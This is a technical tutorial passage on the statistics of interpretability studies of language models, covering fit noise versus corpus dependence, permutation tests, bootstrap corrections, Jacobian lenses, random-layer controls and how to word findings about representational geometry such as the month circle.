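Word distances have a less obvious source of shared error. Suppose the true squared distance between every pair of words is 1, and the fitted vectors have a squared error of 0.01 for common words and 0.50 for rare ones. The estimated squared distance will then average 1.02 between two common words and 2.00 between two rare ones. If the same words are rare in both corpora, the estimated distances will correlate strongly across corpora even though the true distances are all equal. Refits on one corpus will reproduce the same false pattern, so the reliabilities will be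 misleadingly high. Schütt and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating every distance from the product of two independent estimates of the difference, which works equally well for pairs of words.

### A permutation test and negative estimates

If the corpora have no effect, $\hat D$ will still rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large it tends to be by chance. The researcher pools the documents, assigns the labels "Wikipedia" and "software" to them at random, reruns the fits and recomputes $\hat D$. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

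$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the original}}{B+1}.$$

The shuffle should move whole sites if the corpus definition treats a site as the unit, and it should repeat every choice the researcher made from the data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* shows the effect of choosing a layer in a test that shuffles true and false labels. The test's score is the chance that a true statement ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Choosing the best of 29 layers raised the average score on shuffled labels to 0.588. With the real labels, the score on a set of common facts was 0.938. None of the 200 shuffles reached that score, so the p-value was $1/201$, about 0.005.

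For averages over documents, rerunning the fits takes only arithmetic on stored sums. When each fit takes a lot of compute, a researcher can instead shuffle the corpus labels of finished fits, moving all the seeds of one split together. But with two corpora and two splits per corpus, there are only three possible groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.33. Three splits per corpus allow 10 groupings, for a minimum of 0.1, and four allow 35, for a minimum of 0.029. Reaching the usual 5% level therefore requires at least four splits per corpus.

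A low p-value also doesn't mean the difference is large. Any two real corpora probably differ at least slightly, and with enough text the test will detect the difference.

When the true distance is zero, $\hat D$ is negative about half the time. If the squared distance is 0.024 within corpora and 0.022 between them, $\hat D$ is $-0.002$, which is consistent with no corpus dependence. The researcher should report the negative value, because replacing negatives with zero before averaging creates a false effect. If half the layers in a model gave $+0.004$ and the other half $-0.004$, the average would be zero, but replacing the negatives would raise it to 0.002.

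An estimate far below zero suggests a mistake in the grid. For example, if someone split a file sorted by topic down the middle, the two splits of that corpus would differ by more than sampling noise.

### Uncertainty with few corpora

The distance between Wikipedia and software can be precise even though two corpora reveal almost nothing about corpora in general. For a single score that is normally distributed across corpora and has negligible fit noise, the 95% interval for the corpus variance runs from the estimate times the first number below to the estimate times the second:

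| Corpora | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1,018 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |

Adding more text to each corpus doesn't narrow these intervals, and it can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Schütt and colleagues simulated experiments comparing two models that were equally good over a pool of 1,000 images, using only a small sample of the images in each experiment. Tests that accounted only for variation between people declared one model better far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The false positive rate rose as they added people, reaching 60% with 40 people. Adding people made the average for the sampled images more precise but didn't reduce the uncertainty about other images. Adding documents to a study of three corpora would have a similar effect.

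A claim about both new corpora and new concept words needs to account for both sources of uncertainty. As the discussion of crossed resampling explained, a bootstrap over two factors at once counts some of the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by also running a bootstrap over each factor alone. If these give variances of $v_{\text{corpus}}$ and $v_{\text{word}}$, and resampling both gives $v_{\text{both}}$, the corrected variance is approximately

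$$2(v_{\text{corpus}}+v_{\text{word}})-v_{\text{both}}.$$

With variances of 5, 7 and 14, the corrected value is 10. To prevent impossible results, the method keeps this value from falling below either single-factor variance or rising above $v_{\text{both}}$. In the paper's simulations, the method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images. Most studies of model geometry use far fewer than 20 corpora, so their intervals for corpora in general will be rough.

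### Bias that differs between corpora

Subtracting the noise doesn't remove bias in the summary. Suppose a difference-of-means vector has a true squared length of 1 on both corpora, but software documents vary more, so the fit variance is 0.05 on Wikipedia and 0.20 on software. The squared lengths will average 1.05 and 1.20. This gap of 0.15 persists across refits at that sample size, so the grid will correctly show different averages for the two corpora. But the gap comes from the difference in fit variance and would disappear with enough text.

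The inner product of the vectors from two splits, $A_1\cdot A_2$, estimates a squared length without this bias. Many other summaries, such as an effective dimension or the largest eigenvalue, have no equally simple replacement. If their bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, the researcher can correct for it by doubling the value from the full text and subtracting the average of the values from its two halves. In the software example, each half has a squared length of 1.40 on average, so the corrected value is $2\times1.20-1.40=1.00$.

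Krishna uses this correction, called a jackknife, to forecast how much two corpora's predictors will disagree. It reduced the forecasting error by 57–59% when the forecast came from a small sample. But removing bias usually adds variance, so a corrected summary needs its own within-corpus refits to measure its noise. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) studies the trade-off between bias and variance for distances that ignore rotation, and proposes an estimator with an adjustable balance between the two.

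### Dividing a fixed budget

The best grid depends on whether the claim is about particular corpora or about corpora in general. Suppose a researcher can afford 24 fits of equal size, and a single score has the variances from the first grid in the example, 0.018 between corpora and 0.012 between fits. If the scores are normally distributed and the corpora are random draws, the standard errors are:

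| Grid | One corpus's value | Average over corpora in general | Corpus variance, relative to its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 corpora, 8 splits each | 0.039 | 0.081 | 108% |
| 6 corpora, 4 splits each | 0.055 | 0.059 | 74% |
| 12 corpora, 2 splits each | 0.077 | 0.045 | 58% |

To describe three particular corpora, it is best to fit many splits of each. For a claim about corpora in general, 12 corpora with two splits each are much better, though even this grid measures the corpus variance poorly. Using 24 corpora with one fit each would make the overall average slightly more precise, but the researcher could no longer separate corpus dependence from fit noise. Schütt and colleagues similarly advise adding more of whatever limits generalisation, which in their simulations was usually images rather than people. A pilot with three corpora and two splits each would give a first indication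 of whether fit noise is large enough to justify more splits.

For averages over documents, dividing the same text into more splits takes almost no extra compute and helps a little. When the corpora have no effect, using four splits instead of two reduces the spread of $\hat D$ by about 12%, and using even more splits can't reduce it by more than about 18% relative to two. For a sparse autoencoder, each split needs its own training run and has less text to train on, so a few large splits are usually better.

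The number of seeds per split depends on how much work a second seed can reuse. If preparing the activations for a new split costs $c_{\text{split}}$ and each fit costs $c_{\text{fit}}$, the most efficient number is about

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{split}}}{c_{\text{fit}}}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}}.$$

If collecting activations takes four GPU-hours, training an autoencoder on them takes one, and the two kinds of noise are equal, then two seeds per split are best. Fitting a Jacobian lens with random probes requires running the text through the model again each time, so reusing documents with a second seed saves almost no compute. Each fit should therefore use new documents and a new seed, except for a few repeated splits to measure seed noise.

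## What each pattern of variation says about the model

A grid of fits measures fit noise and corpus dependence, but whether either is high depends on the claim being tested. Suppose animal words have a cluster score of 0.30, where zero means no clustering. A change of 0.05 wouldn't overturn the claim that they cluster, but it could reverse the claim that they cluster more tightly than plant words, if plant words score 0.27. The researcher should decide before fitting how large a change would overturn the claim. Fit noise is high if refits on the same corpus often differ by that much. Corpus dependence is high if the recipe's typical values for different corpora differ by that much.

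### The four outcomes

| Fit noise | Estimated corpus dependence | What the researcher can claim | What the researcher can't claim | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The structure is nearly the same on the corpora tested | It holds on all text, or the model's layers learned it | Test a very different corpus and a copy of the model with random layers |
| Low | High | The structure depends on the text, by a measured amount | The model has one such structure for all text | Look for the cause |
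| High | Low | Nothing yet about the effect of the text | The structure is the same across corpora | Use more text, more refits or a coarser summary |
| High | High | Nothing yet, unless the interval excludes zero | The text caused the difference | Reduce the noise, then repeat the grid |

A small estimated difference between corpora is evidence against a large one only if the grid could have detected a large one. Suppose a difference of 0.10 would overturn the claim, and the average scores of four Wikipedia fits and four software fits differ by 0.02. If single fits have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.015 to 0.055, which rules out 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so the data are compatible both with no corpus dependence and with more than three times the amount that would overturn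 the claim. Corpus dependence is then undetermined, and a paper would be wrong to call it absent.

High noise can also create a difference. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the averages of two sets of four fits would differ by at least 0.10 almost half the time, even if the text had no effect.

More refits can settle the question without making any single fit more reliable. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 120 fits per corpus. For an average over documents, using more text in each fit is usually simpler, though lowering the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.02 takes 100 times as much text. Individual dictionary features may stay unstable even with more text, so it is better to make a claim about the subspace they span.

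The same fits can also fall in different rows of the table, depending on the summary used. For example, with He and colleagues' English and Chinese lenses at layer 28 of Ministral-3-8B, disagreement about the top token was about 66 percentage points higher across languages than within a language, but disagreement about the main feature behind it was only about 22 points higher.

### How averaging selects directions

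For a Jacobian lens, low fit noise with high corpus dependence may be a correct result about the model rather than a defect in the method, because of what averaging keeps and discards.

Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of a lens $J$ along an input direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the model's response to a small nudge along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the share of this response that remains after averaging over later token positions, and equals 1 if the nudge has the same effect on every later token. The context coherence $\rho_c$, defined earlier, is the share of that remainder left after also averaging over contexts. The lens's leading direction has the largest product of these three quantities, which favors directions whose effect is both strong and consistent.

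Suppose a nudge along direction A moves the final-layer vector 3 units toward "error" in program code and 3 units away from it in prose, while a nudge along direction B moves it 1 unit the same way in both. A lens fitted on code has strength 3 along A and 1 along B. A lens fitted on prose has the same strengths, but with A's effect reversed. On an even mix of code and prose, A's effects cancel, so the lens has strength 0 along A and 1 along B. With 80% code and 20% prose, the strength along A is $3\times(0.8-0.2)=1.8$.

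In this example, the code and prose lenses disagree because the model uses direction A in opposite ways on the two kinds of text, even with the same weights. Fitting the lenses on more text wouldn't make them agree. The lens fitted on the mixture is more misleading than either, because it omits the direction that has the larger effect in every context.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this kind of cancellation in small two-layer transformers. Each transformer learned to predict tokens that revealed hidden states. For some states, a "key" token could reverse the meaning of the next token. For an ideal predictor, the context coherence falls to zero when reversals happen half the time. The transformers' lenses ranked the states in the predicted order, but the coherence of the state with the most reversals was well above zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information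 in ways that don't depend on context. If so, effects in large models may cancel less completely than in the code and prose example, but the experiments covered only toy models.

Averaging also creates a selection effect. Suppose a researcher fits a lens on a mixture of corpora, takes its 20 leading directions and finds that they reappear when each corpus is tested separately. Averaging favours directions that the model treats alike in all the corpora, so this agreement is partly a result of how the directions were selected. Choosing the directions on some corpora and testing them on others avoids the problem.

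### Directions that explain little variance

A direction can be strong in a lens even if the model's activations hardly vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. The model responds to a small change along direction 1 in the same way everywhere, while its response to direction 2 flips sign between contexts, so the averaged lens keeps only direction 1. The activations can have any variance along the two directions without affecting the Jacobians. If the variance is 0.01 along direction 1 and 1 along direction 2, the lens direction explains about 1% of the total variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to about 99% without changing the lens.

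This fits the original lens study, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, according to Ostrow and colleagues. A small share of variance is therefore not a reason to dismiss a lens direction as noise, and repeated fits are a much better test.

Two methods can also give different results on the same pair of corpora. Software pages might vary more in topic than Wikipedia articles, which would change the principal components of the activations, while small changes along each direction had the same effect on the model's output for both corpora. The principal components would then show high corpus dependence and the lens would show little. These results would be consistent, because the components describe the directions in which activations vary and the lens describes how small changes in activations affect the output.

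### Finding the cause of a corpus effect

A corpus effect may also come from simpler differences between the texts. Each check below changes the recipe or the sample, so the researcher should also apply it to the refits within each corpus and recalculate the noise.

Differences in word frequency are the easiest cause to test. Suppose that, in both corpora, activations along some direction average 0.2 for one word and 0.6 for another. If Wikipedia uses the two words in a ratio of 3 to 1 and the software pages use them in a ratio of 1 to 3, the overall averages are 0.30 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for the software pages. The corpora appear to differ even though each word's average is the same in both. Reweighting the tokens so that each word counts for half of each corpus removes the difference, and both averages become 0.40.

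Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. With weights $w_i$, the effective number of tokens is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ if the tokens are independent. In this example, 1,000 reweighted tokens are as informative as 750 unweighted ones. Words common in one corpus and almost absent from the other would need very large weights, so they are better left out of the comparison.

A corpus may also contain too little of the relevant material. A code corpus might mention months so rarely that no circle of months appears in a fit, even if the model would produce one whenever months came up. The researcher can check this quickly by counting the relevant words in each corpus, then build matched subsets, such as the software pages that name several months and the same number of Wikipedia passages that name them equally often. If the circle appears in both subsets, the original difference came from how often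 the corpora mention months.

Principal component analysis is especially vulnerable to this problem because it can find only directions along which the text varies. A Jacobian lens doesn't need natural variation, since it measures the response to a small change in the activations. It can still miss an effect if later layers respond to a direction only when another feature is active and the corpus never activates that feature.

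Murphy and Brostow use a measure that can help to separate these cases. They weight the lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two words by the covariance $\Sigma$ of activations on real text:

$$v_s^\top\Sigma\,v_t.$$

The covariance gives more weight to directions along which the text varies more. The lens and the covariance can come from different text, so a researcher can replace one and keep the other. Murphy and Brostow did this to test the effect of training. The weighted geometries of different model families had a debiased CKA of 0.91. With the same activations, the CKA fell to 0.58 when they replaced each Jacobian with the identity matrix and to 0.54 when they used Jacobians from random layers.

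The same swap would work with two corpora. If the Wikipedia and software lenses give nearly the same weighted geometry on Wikipedia activations, but the geometry changes when software activations replace them, then the corpora differ in which directions they exercise, and the model carries those directions forward in much the same way. If the geometry changes with the lens while the activations stay fixed, the cause is in the Jacobians. The comparison of English and Chinese lenses by He and colleagues is an example of the second case, because it applies both lenses to the same activations.

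Unusual positions and extreme values can produce a corpus effect too. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1,000 at the first token of every passage and zero elsewhere. Its average is 7.8 for passages of 128 tokens and 15.6 for passages of 64 tokens, so halving the passage length is enough to double it. Dropping the opening tokens from every passage tests for this.

Extreme values affect some estimates much more than others. Murphy and Brostow looked for coordinates that had more than ten times the median variance and dominated a principal direction. In late layers, they found such coordinates in the activations of seven of 17 language models, but in the lens vectors of only two, both from the Gemma-3 family. Clipping extreme activation values at the 95th percentile raised the average similarity between the activations of different model families from 0.76 to 0.88. If clipping makes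 a similar difference to a comparison between corpora, a few extreme values probably account for much of the corpus effect.

If the effect persists after all these checks, the most likely remaining cause is that the model processes the same words differently in different contexts. The researcher can test this directly by placing the same passages after two kinds of opening text, such as 100 tokens of fiction and 100 tokens of software documentation, and fitting only on the passages. The words, their frequencies and their positions are then identical, so any difference beyond the noise must come from the context.

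The word "May" shows how this could affect a geometric claim. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies the circle that the months form in language models. "May" is ambiguous because it is also a verb and a name. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the activations for the months become more circular from layer to layer. Fitting on British political news from 2018, which often mentions Theresa May, might therefore pull "May" off the circle. Restricting the fit to calendar uses should bring it back. Both results would be correct, and together they would show that the model separates the senses of the word.

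### Why a stable structure may not come from the layers

A structure can stay the same across refits and corpora even if the model's layers learned nothing. In a model with random transformer blocks, the lens vectors stay close to the rows of the unembedding matrix, so lenses fitted on Wikipedia, program code or Chinese news would be nearly the same, with low fit noise and low corpus dependence.

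The random-block comparison described earlier is one of several controls that Murphy and Brostow ran between model families:

| What represents each word | Debiased CKA between families |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors with shuffled word labels | 0.002 |
| Lens vectors from re-initialised blocks, with the trained unembedding matrix (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Lens vectors from trained layers | 0.78 |
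| Lens vectors from trained layers, after regressing out word statistics | 0.72 |

The unembedding matrix is learned during training, so its score of 0.64 isn't an artefact, but the score gives no evidence about what the layers between input and output have learned.

The layers seem to add structure beyond the similarities between unembedding vectors. When Murphy and Brostow regressed those similarities out of each model's lens similarities, the residuals still agreed across families, with a CKA of 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. This is better evidence than the difference between 0.64 and 0.78, because CKA scores can't be subtracted like shares of a total.

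Comparing lenses only with shuffled labels could lead to the wrong conclusion. Murphy and Brostow trained simple classifiers on 14 image encoders trained without labels, fitted lenses through those classifiers, and compared the lenses with those of language models. The average score for shared nearest neighbours was 0.140, ten times the 0.014 expected from shuffled labels. But when they gave the encoders random layers and trained new classifiers, the score rose to 0.174, so the trained layers had apparently made the lenses less like those of language models.

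The equivalent control for a single model is to repeat the grid on a copy with random layers. If the animal cluster scores 0.30 in the trained model and 0.28 in the random copy, its stability across corpora is weak evidence that training the layers produced the cluster. The evidence would be much stronger if the score in the copy were near zero.

Passing this control wouldn't show that the model uses the structure either. Showing that requires an intervention. For each of 300 words, Murphy and Brostow added the word's lens vector to the activations of 19 language models. In 18 of the models, 92–100% of the words became the top prediction when their vectors were added. The effects on other words also matched the lens's predictions fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. However, each added vector was as long as a typical activation, so the test shows what these directions can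 do at that size, which may differ from what they do in ordinary text.

### Geometry from word statistics

Alternatively, the layers may have learned a structure that reflects simple patterns in language. The months are the clearest case. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each one is, depends mainly on the time between them. January and March have about the same association as June and August.

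A table of these associations has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one month each time. The main patterns of variation in such a table are waves, and the strongest one completes a single cycle per year. Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, therefore place month $m$ at a point proportional to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

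in their two leading dimensions, and these 12 points form a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings and find closely matching shapes in large language models. Their theory also covers years, which form an open curve, and places on a map.

The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. The researchers took co-occurrence statistics for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removed all 144 entries for pairs of months and computed new embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left "May" out of this analysis). Many other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". The removed entries have little influence compared with these associations.

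This experiment changed the statistics a model learns from, not the fitting corpus, so it doesn't measure corpus dependence. But it gives reason to expect the circle to reappear on many fitting corpora, since so many words support it. A stable circle is good evidence that a language model has learned the seasonal associations of words. It is much weaker evidence that the model has learned a procedure for counting months, because a word-embedding model has the same circle but can't carry out any procedure.

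The agreement between families that remains after the control in the last row of the table of controls could still come from statistics that the models' training data share. Murphy and Brostow calculated word associations from 100 million tokens of WikiText-103 and took a second set of similarities from GloVe, a standard collection of word embeddings. Regressing both out of the lens similarities lowered the agreement only from 0.78 to 0.72, but this removes only what these two sources capture. Language models learn from far more text and can pick up patterns longer than word pairs. The result also covers 1,456 words of many kinds, so it doesn't conflict with a strong effect of word statistics on a small ordered set such as the months.

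### All text or a stated domain

Someone could argue that a structure is a fact about the model only if it holds on all text. The weights don't change with the input, so whether a claim about the model is true arguably shouldn't depend on the input either. Narrow tests have also misled researchers, as when BERT neurons seemed to represent a different concept in each dataset. And a monitor for deception in a model's activations will run on kinds of text that its designers didn't anticipate.

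This standard is too strict as a general rule. Nobody can test all text, so a universal claim always goes beyond the evidence. The standard would also exclude structures like direction A, which strongly affects both code and prose, but in different ways. Transformers are built to let context change how they process a word, so a description of only what never changes would leave out much of what they do.

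The alternative is to limit the claim to a stated domain and refit for others. For its image-encoder lens, *JLD* recommends collecting about 100 representative images from the new domain that don't appear in the evaluation data, then refitting with the same encoder, layer, output target and normalisation.

A domain-limited claim is useful only if it could turn out to be false, so anyone should be able to tell whether a new document belongs to the domain without looking at the model's activations. This is possible for "English encyclopedia articles" but not for "text on which the model represents truth as a direction", because any failure would fall outside that domain. The researcher should also name the domain before seeing the results and test the claim on a new source within it, such as a different encyclopedia.

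Under these conditions, stating the domain where an estimate holds is the better default for research on how a model works. The stricter standard suits estimates that people will rely on everywhere. For example, a truth direction that changes between news and dialogue may be an interesting finding about the model, but it is a fault in a lie detector that has to work on both.

### Wording the result

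These example sentences use invented numbers, as if from four fits per corpus. They are meant for a paper that also gives the recipe, the sample size and the definition of each corpus, and whose researchers decided in advance that a difference of 0.10 would matter.

| Outcome | Model sentences |
|---|---|
| Low noise, low corpus dependence | "At layer 14, animal words had an average cluster score of 0.30 on Wikipedia and 0.28 on news. The difference of 0.02 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.04) is below our limit of 0.10. A copy of the model with random layers scored 0.03. We did not test code, dialogue or other languages." |
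| Low noise, high corpus dependence | "The average cluster score was 0.30 on Wikipedia and 0.12 on software pages, a difference of 0.18 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.20). Matching word frequencies reduced the difference to 0.11. We therefore report a separate score for each corpus." |
| High noise, low estimated corpus dependence | "The average scores on Wikipedia and software pages differed by 0.02, but the 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.37. These fits cannot show whether the cluster depends on the text." |
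| High noise, high estimated corpus dependence | "The average scores on Wikipedia and software pages differed by 0.25 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.60). Single fits on one corpus had a standard deviation of 0.20, so noise alone could explain the difference, and we do not attribute it to the text." |
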